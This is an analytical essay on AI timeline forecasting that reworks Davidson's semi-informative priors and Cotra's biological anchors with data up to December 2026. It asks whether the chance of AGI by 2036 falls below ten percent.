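This mistake is easy to make because judging a source by what it claims is often sensible. *Knowledge through social networks* describes this as one of the few strategies open to people who can't check a source directly. Participants did this in the experiments in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, rating a source as more reliable when it made a claim they already expected.

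Suppose Ann thinks a claim has a 10% chance of being true, and Bob thinks it has a 90% chance. Then a source supports the claim, and both had thought the source equally likely to be good (right nine times in ten) or useless (right half the time). Ann's confidence that the source is good should fall from 50% to 26%, while Bob's should rise to 62%. Neither has made an error, but their ratings of the source now partly reflect their starting opinions. If Bob then tells Ann that the most reliable sources agree with him, he is counting his own opinion twice.

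Alexander comes close to judging the corrected model by its answer when he remarks that its date of 2030 "matches the current vibes". AGI hasn't arrived, so agreement with current opinion can't confirm the model, and models like this one helped shape that opinion. The better reason to prefer the corrected version is that its figure for algorithmic progress agrees with what happened between 2020 and 2025, which we could have checked without looking at the date the model gives.

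### When agreement between methods counts for less

Karnofsky's 2021 case was stronger because several methods seemed to agree. But agreement is only impressive if the methods could easily have disagreed, and if two of them use the same wrong number, they will share the resulting error.

Averaging several forecasting methods helps less when their errors are correlated. Suppose the methods are about equally accurate and the correlation between the errors of any two is r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Averaging n of them is then as good as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. If r is 0.5, six methods are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and adding more never brings the total to two. Nobody has measured r for AI forecasts, but it is surely well above zero.

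Many of the reports behind Karnofsky's table came from Open Philanthropy, and Davidson wrote two of them, the report on semi-informative priors and the main study of explosive growth. His 2023 extension of Cotra's model also repeated her low figure for algorithmic progress, so its late dates did little to confirm hers. Cotra's model may also have influenced *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress from Kokotajlo's group. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* reports that Kokotajlo allegedly described the scenario as based on her model, with his own estimate of the computing needed for AGI. Open Philanthropy also helped pay for the analysis of Tetlock's old forecasts, though other funders had paid to collect them decades earlier.

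Forecasters' interests can also bias a group of forecasts in the same direction. Karnofsky compares asking AI researchers about AI timelines to asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting.

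These are good reasons to check a forecast carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong. Tetlock and colleagues expected nuclear experts to exaggerate the danger of proliferation because it made their work seem important, but found that the experts exaggerated it less than everyone else did. Company leaders have an interest in making exciting predictions, yet they came closest in Todd's comparison. If Open Philanthropy's concern about AI had biased Cotra's model, we would expect the model's dates to be too early, but its main error made them too late.

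A small field isn't wrong just because it is small. Karnofsky argues that if people ignored every idea that lacked an expert consensus, it is hard to see how a new idea could win acceptance, even a true one. He says he and his colleagues produced the reports partly to give critics something definite to attack.

The later history of biological anchors supports his case for publishing. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out that the figure for algorithmic progress rested on little research, and Hobbhahn correctly guessed that it was too low. They could do this because Cotra had published the figure and admitted how little time she had spent on it.

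## Priors drawn from the length of AI research

People have been trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) for seventy years without success. Davidson asked how much we can infer from that fact alone about when they will succeed. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that founded the field. Once a year this person learns how many people work on AI, how much computing power they use and whether AGI exists yet, but learns nothing else about what AI systems can do. Davidson asks what probability this person should have given in 2021 to AGI being built by the end of 2036.

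### Laplace's rule

Davidson starts from a puzzle posed by Pierre-Simon Laplace. If all you know is that the sun has risen on each of the last N days, how likely is it to rise tomorrow? Laplace assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising every day, and that before any observations, every value of this chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After N sunrises, the probability of another is (N + 1)/(N + 2). This is the fraction of days with a sunrise if we add two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

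Laplace's rule can be applied to AGI by treating each year since 1956 as a trial that could have produced it. After 64 failures by the end of 2020, the rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in 2021, then 1/67 in 2022 if 2021 fails, and so on. The chance that all sixteen years from 2021 through 2036 fail is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or about 80%. The rule therefore gives about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

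Davidson doesn't believe this figure, because the same rule would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50% chance of AGI in their first year and 91% within ten. Ambitious research almost never succeeds that fast, and a forecast that starts out so optimistic will still be too optimistic after 64 years without success. The rule also depends on an arbitrary choice of time unit. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the chance of success in the first decade rises from 91% to 99%.

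### A lower starting probability

His solution is to choose the probability that the first trial succeeds, instead of accepting Laplace's 50%. In terms of imaginary observations, he keeps the one success but adds more failures. With b imaginary failures, the first-trial probability is 1/(b + 1). Statisticians call this starting belief a Beta(1, b) distribution. After n real failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(b + n + 1), and the same cancelling as before gives a simple formula:

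chance of success in the next k trials = k / (b + n + k)

Laplace's rule sets b to 1. Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability is 1/300, so b is 299. The table applies the formula from the end of 2020 (n = 64, k = 16) and from the end of 2026 (n = 70, k = 10). The last column is a new calculation and assumes that AGI doesn't arrive in the rest of this year.

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, from the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, from the end of 2026 |
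|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 19.8% | 12.3% |
| 1/50 | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |

Every figure in the last column is five eighths of the one beside it. The failures and the years left always add up to 80, so the denominator stays the same and the probability falls in proportion to the years left.

At a first-trial probability of 1/300, seventy failures reduce the chance of success in the next year only to 1/370, so the low result comes almost entirely from the initial belief that AGI would be hard. Davidson concludes that "we've been trying for ages and failing" is a poor argument for a very low probability. Anyone who assigns a 1% probability must have expected, before research began, that AGI would take many centuries.

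For the formula to give ten percent from the end of 2026, b would have to be 20, which means starting with an even chance of AGI by 1976. Davidson thinks a first-trial probability above 1/50 would be difficult to justify, so if we count calendar years from 1956, every starting value he finds defensible now gives less than ten percent. In 2021, a first-trial probability of 1/81 was enough to reach ten percent, and he would have found that value high but not absurd.

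Two other choices affect the result less. One is the number of imaginary successes, which controls how quickly we learn from failure. Suppose we start with a 1/100 chance per year and then see fifty failures. With one imaginary success, the chance falls to 1/150, which seems reasonable to Davidson. With a tenth of a success it falls to 1/600, and with ten it falls only to 1/105. He prefers values between a half and one. At a first-trial probability of 1/300, using a half instead of one lowers the 2021 figure only from 4.2% to 3.6%.

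The other choice is when to start counting. People have wanted machines to do their work since ancient times, and if we count every year since 5000 BC as a full trial, the chance by 2036 is 0.2%. But technology progressed very slowly for most of that time. When Davidson weights each year by the size of the world's population, or by how fast the economy or technology grew, the period before 1956 counts as 139 to 220 modern years, and the chance rises to about 3%.

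### Where one in three hundred comes from

Davidson chooses the first-trial probability by looking at how long comparable developments have taken. He puts most weight on technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build, and lists eleven, with a median completion time of 75 years. Because all eleven succeeded, he also allows for projects that failed. His cautious estimate is a 25% chance of success within a century of sustained effort, which gives a first-trial probability of 1/300. An optimist might say 50% within fifty years, which gives about 1/50.

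He used two other arguments to set upper limits on the first-trial probability. The first is that inventions that transform work and society are rare. If there have been two so far, and they are more likely when technology is advancing quickly, the probability should be below about 1/130. The second is that the method shouldn't predict too many such inventions when applied to everything scientists are working on. He supposed that they were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020 and that we should expect fewer than 0.5 successes per decade, which suggests a limit of about 1/100.

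The best data are on famous mathematical conjectures, of which mathematicians resolve about one in 170 each year. Davidson gives these data the least weight, because proving a theorem isn't much like building AGI.

He calls all these arguments "fairly weak" and says one could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction. In the 2021 calculation, a factor of three either way gives a range of 1.6% to 8.9%. Reviewers suggested other comparisons, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation, turning lead into gold and flying to the moon, which would point to a much lower figure. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to the report, calls the choice of comparisons one of the most important parts of the framework. The guide mistakenly gives the first-trial probability as 4%, which is roughly the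 resulting chance of AGI by 2036.

### Counting researchers and computing power

A year in which thousands of people work on AI is surely more likely to produce AGI than one in which a few dozen do. Davidson therefore also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. He uses percentages because he doesn't know even roughly how much work AGI requires. On this definition, going from 1,000 researcher-years to 1,010 is as likely to produce AGI as going from 100,000 to 101,000.

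Davidson supports this with a standard economic model of research, in which the level of technology A grows at a rate of δLA^φ. L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ measures how far earlier discoveries make later ones easier. If φ is below 1, as the history of twentieth-century research suggests, A is proportional to a power of the total research done so far. Each 1% increase in total research then improves the technology by a fixed percentage. Davidson also assumes that each such improvement has the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

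He set the first-trial probability so that this version would match the calendar version if AI research had grown at 4.3% a year, the average for American research between 1930 and 2014. The number of AI papers had actually grown by about 11% a year. At that rate, each year counts as roughly two and a half years in the calendar version, and the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4% to 8%.

Davidson's third definition of a trial is a 1% increase in the computing used for the largest AI training run so far. Computing gets cheaper and companies had been spending more on it, so many more of these trials would occur by 2036. The result depends on how much companies spend, so he considered a cautious forecast, in which the largest training run in 2036 costs $100 million, and an aggressive one, in which it costs $100 billion.

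He also needed a first-trial probability for computing, and one of his methods compared computing with research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computing needed for an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total AI research roughly doubled in that time, so he treated one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computing. His other methods start from guesses about how much computing a human brain performs as a person grows up, or how much all animal brains performed during evolution. Averaging over the methods and both spending forecasts gives a 15% chance of AGI by 2036.

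For his final estimate, Davidson gave each definition of a trial a 30% weight and kept 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then adjusted the weights for the absence of AGI by 2020, so that versions which had confidently expected it by then count for less. This gives 7.5%, which he rounds to 8%. The two ends of his range combine assumptions that all push the same way:

| | Low | Central | High |
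|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability, in calendar years | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on computing | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |

The high estimate also starts counting most of its trials in 2000, because that is roughly when a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as a human brain has. The later start leaves fewer past failures to lower the estimate. Davidson set the weights by intuition, and anyone who thinks computing drives AI progress could use his framework to defend a figure above ten percent.

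### The same method in December 2026

Davidson calculated that his estimate would fall from 8.0% to 4.6% if AGI hadn't arrived by 2025. But this relies on his cautious 2021 forecast of growth in computing, and actual growth has been faster. The following calculation is a rough attempt to update the 4.6% figure.

Davidson's data stop with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020 that took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. If we take Scott Alexander's figure for the growth of effective compute since then and divide out the gains from better algorithms, training compute grew about 3.6-fold a year. Over six years, that is about 2,200-fold growth, as much as Davidson's cautious forecast allowed by 2036. His aggressive forecast allowed about two-millionfold growth, which would leave roughly another thousandfold to come.

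A thousandfold increase uses up three of the 6.3 tenfold increases that remained in the aggressive forecast at the end of 2020. In three of the four methods based on computing power, the probability falls in proportion to the tenfold increases left, just as the calendar version falls with the years left. Their results drop from 13–22% to 6–10%. The fourth method assumes that AGI is very likely by the time a training run uses as much computing as evolution did, and spreads the probability evenly over the tenfold increases up to that point. Its result drops from 29% to about 16%. The average of the four reduced results is about 10%.

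| What counts as a trial | From the end of 2020 | From the end of 2026 (calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 4% | 3% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 8% | 5% |
| 1% more training compute | 15% | 10% |

The researcher-year figure assumes the field has kept growing by 11% a year. The computing figure would be higher if training compute kept growing 3.6-fold a year until 2036. But a single training run would then cost about $37 trillion if computing gets cheaper only as fast as Davidson assumed. Faster growth since 2021 has raised the number of trials still to come, but it has also added many past trials that didn't produce AGI. Weighting the three versions equally gives about 6%, or slightly less after allowing for the chance that AGI is impossible.

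### Objections to the model

One objection to a model that gives AGI the same chance of arriving every year is that nobody could have built it in 1957. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, one reader made this argument using the light bulb. Inventors in ancient Greece could have worked on one for centuries without success. By the early nineteenth century people were making expensive, short-lived electric lights, and by the end of the century success was close to inevitable. Another reader replied that Edison found a good filament by trying thousands of materials, each something like a lottery ticket. The first reader answered that Edison's search came at the very end of the process, and that a constant chance may be reasonable over such a short period but not over the whole history of an invention.

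Davidson agrees that the assumption is unrealistic but says it hardly affects the answer. He built versions in which AGI requires several separate achievements, which makes early success almost impossible. If these versions give the same chance of AGI within the first hundred years, they give a somewhat higher chance by 2036, because probability moves from the 1950s and 1960s to later years. The calendar figure rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. Versions in which the steps must happen in order give similar results.

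This is a good reply to the objection that the early years distort the result, but it works only because Davidson's model does not specify how many steps remain.

The academic reviewer who disliked the use of a single probability also worried that the report left out complications. If AGI needs three breakthroughs, the reviewer argued, we should revise the inputs after each one. A government might also turn against AI research, or one country might attack another to stop it from reaching AGI first. The reviewer thought ten clever people would probably come up with many more, but still found the report the most serious attempt at the question they had seen. Davidson accepted that it probably leaves out things nobody has thought of, and said people should treat it as one perspective among several.

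The economist Robin Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) opens with a complaint about mathematical papers that make readers dig for scattered key assumptions. This is a real difficulty with Davidson's report, because its final figure depends on four weights and about a dozen other inputs. Davidson also published a calculator in which readers can enter their own values.

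Another worry is that the method would make almost anything look likely, including alchemists soon turning lead into gold after centuries of trying. Davidson answers that the inputs for alchemy would be different. The count would start much earlier, hardly anyone is working on the problem now, and it deserves a higher initial chance of being impossible. Human brains show that general intelligence is possible, and the alchemists had no comparable evidence. The reply is convincing, but it implies that the forecast depends mostly on judgement about the inputs.

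### The progress that the model leaves out

The person in isolation learns each December that AGI still doesn't exist, and lowers the probability of AGI a little. The reduction is the same whether AI systems could barely solve simple puzzles that year or could prove theorems. According to Todd's review of forecasts, AI had solved a major open problem in mathematics by September 2026, but the model counts 2026 as a failure in the same way as 1957.

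One of Davidson's examples shows how much the probability of AGI can depend on knowing how many parts of the problem remain. Suppose AGI consists of several independent parts, people have worked on all of them since 1956, and Laplace's rule applies to each. If one part was still missing in 2020, the chance of finishing by 2036 is 20%. If two were missing, it is 4%, and if three were missing, it is 0.8%. Learning that one part is left rather than three therefore multiplies the probability by 25, far more than any change in the start date or the number of imaginary successes within his preferred range.

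The information he left out in 2021 suggested a lower figure, at least for the next few years. He wrote that AI was nowhere near being able to run a company, write a novel, be a good parent or conduct scientific research, and that this should make people doubt that AGI was only a few years away. He was right that it wouldn't come by 2025. But his list included research, which AI can now do in mathematics, so the same kind of evidence now suggests a higher figure.

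He also noticed that the model counts the rapid growth in the number of AI researchers only as more attempts. People move into a field partly because it is making progress, so the growth is also a sign that the earlier work was going well.

Davidson said a prior like this stops being useful when there is a better way to forecast, such as using the announced release date for the next iPhone or projecting the measured growth in the number of transistors on a chip. The case for relying on his prior was strongest when people had little idea how much progress AGI required or how fast AI was progressing. They still can't confidently estimate how much progress remains, but they know far more about its pace than they did in 2021.

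Raising a prior of 5% to a probability of 10% requires evidence about twice as likely to appear if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it isn't. The evidence has to be about four times as likely if the prior is 2.6%, the calendar-year figure, and eleven times as likely if the prior is 1%. A factor of two is a modest requirement given everything that has happened in AI since 2021, much of which came sooner than most forecasters expected.

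Someone who always thought that machines would master mathematics and programming early, then struggle for decades with the rest of human work, would have expected these results anyway and should hardly change their estimate. That is a coherent reason to stay below ten percent in December 2026, but it relies on a claim about how AI works, and Davidson kept such claims out of his model. His prior is a credible starting point and is below ten percent, but he offered it as an estimate to revise in the light of other evidence. It can't support a low probability today unless that evidence turns out to be weak.

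## Forecasts from the computing power needed to train advanced AI

Unlike Davidson's prior, which uses no information about how AI works, Cotra's 2020 biological anchors model is based on the fact that AI systems have improved mainly because developers trained them with more computing power.

The forecasting model covers one route to transformative AI, in which a developer trains a single very large AI model and then runs many copies of it. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022) explains that Cotra first estimated how many arithmetic operations the training would take with 2020 methods, then projected when that many would become affordable.

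### How much computing the training would take

The human brain is proof that general intelligence is possible, so Cotra used it to estimate the computing power needed to train advanced AI. Because it isn't obvious what counts as "training" a brain, she tried six answers, which she called anchors.

The lifetime anchor counts the computing a brain does from birth to age 32. That comes to about 10²⁷ operations, which Cotra raised to 10²⁸, partly because machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. The evolution anchor counts the computing done by every nervous system since the first neurons. She assumed about 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any one time and the average one had the brain of a nematode worm, which gives 10⁴¹ operations.

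The three neural network anchors start from how much computing the brain does each second, and estimate how much practice an artificial network of similar power would need. The calculation multiplies three quantities:

training compute = operations per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

A model gets one second of experience when it processes as much data as a person takes in during one second, or three to four words of text. The number of examples depends on the model's size, and Cotra estimated it from experiments on existing AI systems. She called the number of seconds per example the effective horizon length, which is roughly the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. This is about a second for predicting the next word, but could be months for planning a research project.

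A horizon a thousand times longer means training takes a thousand times as much computing power. Cotra didn't know which horizon was right, so she used three: a short one of up to 1,000 seconds, a medium one of up to a million seconds (about twelve days) and a long one of up to a billion seconds (about 32 years). Karnofsky reports that technical reviewers found this the most contentious part of the analysis. Many long tasks break down into short ones. For example, a model that can always write a good next sentence may be able to write a whole essay.

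The genome anchor also starts from the brain's speed, but assumes that the model needs only as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes. Cotra gave the neural network anchors a combined 65% of the weight, the genome and evolution anchors 10% each, and the lifetime anchor 5%. She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six anchors were far too low.

### When developers could afford it

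Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ operations in 2020 and that this number would double every two and a half years. Better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three years. The most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that cost would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

Under these assumptions, a training run in 2036 would cost $45 billion, and each dollar would buy about 84 times as many operations as in 2020. Algorithmic efficiency, doubling every two and a half years, would also increase by a factor of 84. The run would therefore be equivalent to about 3 × 10³¹ operations with 2020 algorithms.

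The table compares that figure with each anchor. Its last column is a rough calculation that assumes each requirement has a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude (a factor of a hundred) around its median.

| Anchor | Median requirement, in operations | Chance that it is affordable by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 96% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 40% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 23% |
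| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 7% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | under 1% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | close to zero |

Weighting these chances by Cotra's confidence in each anchor gives about 15%, the same as her own figure for 2036. According to Epoch AI, the full model gave 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

Most of the 2036 figure comes from the two cheapest anchors. Someone convinced that a transformative model must practise tasks lasting hours or longer would have put the chance at around 5%. Otherwise, getting below ten percent in 2020 required cutting the computing available in 2036 by about a factor of ten. Any one of these changes would have done it:

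- Spending on the largest run reaches only about $4 billion by 2036.
- Hardware takes five and a half years to double in value for money, or algorithms take that long to double in efficiency.
- Every requirement is ten times higher.

None of these would have seemed outlandish at the time. Cotra warned in *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that announced the model, that she had concentrated on its structure and that her numbers were "very much in flux". The model also estimated only when the computing power would be affordable. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* notes that she expected it to overstate the chance of transformative AI in the first few years, because developers would also need data, testing and regulatory approval. For dates ten to fifty years ahead, she couldn't tell whether its estimates were too high or too low.

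### Why Cotra doubled her estimate in 2022

Two years later, Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. These were her overall views, and she didn't calculate them by rerunning the model.

Her main reason was that she now thought automating most of the work of AI research would be enough for AI to be transformative. She had previously been imagining AI that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, particularly scientific research. If people needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, automated AI researchers who made progress ten times faster would need only one. Automating a single field should also take a smaller model and shorter training tasks than automating all of science.

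She also corrected a mistake about hardware. Newer chips were about two and a half times better than the one she had used, big companies paid about 40% of the rental price, and developers used about half of a chip's capacity instead of a third. Together these made computing nearly ten times cheaper than she had assumed. In the rough calculation above, that correction alone raises the chance by 2036 from 15% to 23%.

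Other evidence moved Cotra less. AI systems had continued to improve as they got bigger, and scores on some tests had risen faster than forecasters expected, but companies had found fewer valuable uses for language models than she would have guessed. She calculated that raising her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35% meant treating everything she had learned as about three times as likely if it arrives by then as if it doesn't.

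The lower bar makes her 35% hard to compare with Karnofsky's claim, which was about automating science and technology as a whole. If automated AI research quickly leads to automated science, the two milestones are only a year or so apart. A commenter doubted this, arguing that a shortage of computing power limits even many small experiments, so automating human labour might not speed up AI research very much. In that case, some of the 35% covers scenarios in which AI research has been automated but science as a whole has not.

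Cotra also acknowledged social pressure. Most of her friends and colleagues expected transformative AI soon, and for two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late and rarely that they were too early. But she also thought that wanting to look consistent might be making her change her mind too slowly.

Her 2022 forecast gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2026. If we rule out arrival by 2026 and leave the rest of her forecast unchanged, the chance by 2036 is 28%.

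### The model with superforecasters' inputs

The clearest way to get a low figure from Cotra's model is to keep her anchors and change the other inputs. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* does this with forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Just over thirty superforecasters predicted the price of computing, the cost of the largest training run and the efficiency of algorithms.

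The superforecasters' median answers lower the chance that the necessary computing is affordable to about 3% by 2030, 20% by 2050 and 60% by 2100. A straight line between the 2030 and 2050 figures gives about 8% by 2036. The same method gives 19% for Cotra's own results, but her actual figure was 15%, so the true result of the rerun is probably closer to 6%. Straight-line estimates from the superforecasters' inputs range from about 3% with the most conservative to about 14% with the most aggressive.

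So the method can yield less than ten percent with inputs from people who have good forecasting records. The superforecasters would probably have gone lower, since Hadshar doubts that they would accept the rest of the model. When asked directly, they gave a 3.75% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a year by 2070. The rerun gives a 35% chance of enough computing power to train transformative AI by then.

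Most of the gap between the rerun and the original comes from different assumptions about spending. Cotra worked backwards from what companies would pay for a transformative model, while many of the superforecasters started from what training runs cost in 2022 and added a modest amount. One team noted that costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years. In a companion analysis, Hadshar quotes another team's suggestion that the recent spending might be researchers showing off, and that "companies are about to come to their senses".

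They didn't. The last column of this table uses estimates from Epoch AI, most of them collected by Crox (2025), in *Takeoff speeds update*.

| Input | Cotra | XPT superforecasters | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | About $400 million for GPT-4.5, released in 2025 |
| Time for spending to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | About 9 months |
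| Time for the price of computing to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.5 to 2.3 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the computing needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 7 to 8 months |

At the superforecasters' rate, the largest training run in 2036 would cost about $95 million. OpenAI had already spent roughly four times that on GPT-4.5, and spending has risen much further since. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's computing bill at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The low result was reasonable given the evidence in 2022, but it depended on a spending forecast that proved far too low.

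Cotra's projection of physical computing has held up well. Her inputs put the largest training run of 2026 at about 7 × 10²⁶ operations, and growth of 3.6-fold a year since GPT-3 gives nearly the same number. This was partly luck, because she overestimated the price of a run and underestimated how much computing a dollar would buy, and the two errors offset each other.

Cotra's inaccurate estimate was the one for algorithms, which implied a fivefold gain between 2020 and 2026, whereas a threefold gain every year comes to about 700-fold over that period. Alexander explains that she based it on an easy image-recognition task for which researchers had already made the simplest improvements. He adds that later research found rates of progress differed about tenfold between easy and hard tasks. The superforecasters' estimate for algorithms was better than Cotra's, although their question was also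 about image recognition.

### The anchors from December 2026

If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since GPT-3, today's largest training runs are equivalent to roughly 5 × 10²⁹ operations with 2020 algorithms. That is fifty times the lifetime anchor's median and about 1/200 of the short-horizon median.

The table keeps Cotra's anchors and weights, and removes the possibilities that the absence of transformative AI has already ruled out.

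| Growth in effective compute until the end of 2036 | Chance that the training is affordable by then |
|---|---|
| 10.7-fold a year, as since 2020 | 80% |
| 3.6-fold a year, with no further progress in algorithms | 50% |
| 3.6-fold a year until 2030, then 35% a year from cheaper hardware alone | 20% |
| About 50% a year throughout | 10% |

The first row is unrealistic because money will run short. Crox estimates that companies can keep up the recent growth in computing only until about 2030. After that, building the data centres to train and run each new generation would cost close to $1 trillion. Cotra made a similar point in 2022 when readers asked why her yearly probability dropped sharply after 2040. She replied that transformative AI is most likely to arrive while spending is growing quickly, and that if it doesn't, spending growth will slow and so will the rise in probability.

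The third row assumes that slowdown and no further improvement in algorithms, and still gives 20%. Hardware has been getting 35% to 60% better value each year, so reaching ten percent would require spending to stop growing and algorithms to stop improving almost immediately. Otherwise, with growth of 3.6-fold a year, Cotra's requirements would all have to be about 40,000 times higher for the chance to fall below ten percent.

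These percentages depend on the assumed spread around each anchor and on the assumption that measured gains in algorithms apply equally to the abilities a transformative model needs. But the main result doesn't require the percentages to be very precise. In 2020, a tenfold error in the estimate of available computing power was enough to move the model's forecast below ten percent. Now it would take an error of at least several thousandfold, or an abrupt end to growth.

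### Davidson's takeoff model and the Direct Approach

In 2023 Davidson extended Cotra's model to include the effect of AI on its own development. As AI does more of the research, progress speeds up, and as AI earns more money, companies invest more in it. His median estimate of the computation needed to train AI that can do all cognitive work was about 10³⁶ operations with 2022 algorithms, far above most of Cotra's anchors. Even so, when he drew the inputs at random from ranges he considered plausible, the model gave a 10% chance of such AI by 2029, 20% by 2032 and 50% by 2043, which implies about 30% by 2036.

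Crox's update of this model, which moved its date to about 2030, changed both the growth rates and the estimate of the computing power required. Changing only the growth rates, using Epoch AI's figures for computing and algorithms, moves full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also lowered the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² operations by assuming that the best AI of 2024 could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and using Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% would take about a millionfold increase in effective compute. Both changes together bring full automation to late 2028.

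Crox admits that the 2.5% is hard to ground in data, and his dates are much less secure than the growth rates. His conservative scenario, which assumes that AI could automate less in 2024 and that progress slows, still reaches full automation in 2035. Each date depends on a particular set of assumptions and has no probability attached, but the conservative result doesn't support a probability below ten percent for transformative AI by 2036.

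Epoch AI's Direct Approach, also from 2023, estimates the computing power needed without using comparisons to the brain. It uses scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors fall as its training compute rises. With Epoch AI's default inputs, the chance of transformative AI is 50% by 2036 and 70% by 2050. These figures come from extending past trends, and Epoch AI said they weren't its staff's considered views.

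Hadshar also put superforecasters' inputs into this model, which moved the median to 2065 and lowered the chance by 2050 to 38%. If the annual hazard were constant from 2023, the chance by 2036 would be about 20%. The same group's forecasts of spending and algorithms therefore seem to give less than ten percent in Cotra's model and more than ten percent in this one, so Cotra's low figure depends on her brain-based requirements as well as on slow growth.

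### Objections to forecasting from compute

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about advanced AI, rejected the whole approach. He saw no reason to treat the brain's computing power as a guide to how much the first transformative AI will need. He also expected researchers to find a new method that would make the calculation irrelevant, just as nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 but people could in 1920. Alexander judged that no change that large had happened by early 2026 and that AI had kept improving at a fairly predictable rate.

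Yudkowsky raised his objection to argue for earlier dates. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), he had offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not altogether seriously. On its own, the point about brains leaves the computing requirement uncertain in both directions. A sceptic who uses it to argue that the true figure is thousands of times higher than Cotra's needs a separate reason for thinking so.

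Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the model useful for setting bounds on the date. Some readers took the evolution anchor as the upper bound, since repeating all of evolution ought to be enough to produce intelligence. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's* points out that the anchor leaves out the computing power needed to simulate the world in which animals evolved, which could be enormous. The objection is sound but matters little for 2036, because the evolution anchor contributes almost nothing to the probability of transformative AI by then.

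The more serious objection for our purposes is that computing power may not be enough. Developers also need a way for a model to practise the hardest parts of science a vast number of times, and Karnofsky accepted that this might be prohibitively difficult. Some critics go further and argue that people reason in ways that no amount of training can reproduce. Karnofsky replied that such critics have a poor record of predicting what would be hard for AI, and that researchers would have several decades to discover whatever was missing. His second point is weaker when the question is about the next ten years.

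Data could be one such obstacle. Cotra's median model needed about 22 trillion examples, and a reader of her 2022 update cited an estimate that only about 3.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text were publicly available. Another reader expected researchers to get around the shortage within a few years, now that they knew about it. AI has improved since then, but in November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities, on real office tasks from its own staff, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

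If computing power is what limits AI, governments could also slow its progress by controlling chip factories, which are few, expensive and hard to hide. Cotra's model leaves out any event that stops the normal progress of AI research, and one reader argued that this is a large omission. Others answered that governments would react too late, or would want the technology for themselves.

If these doubts persuade someone that there is an even chance that an obstacle other than computing power will delay transformative AI until after 2036, the 20% from the slow-growth scenario falls to 10%. To bring the 50% from the faster scenario down to 10%, they would need to be 80% sure of such an obstacle. In 2020 Cotra thought it 80% likely that scaling up the methods of the time would work, given a large but not astronomical amount of computing power.

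## Forecasts from trends in what AI systems can do

Cotra had to guess how much computing power a transformative AI would need. Forecasters can avoid that guess by measuring how fast AI's capabilities are improving, then extending the trend. Most forecasts of this kind start from METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete.

### How METR measures progress

METR has 228 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to do most of them, so that it knows how long they take a person. Then it gives the tasks to an AI and fits a curve to the results:

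chance of success on a task of length t = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the time horizon at any success rate p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). Here h is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the AI succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

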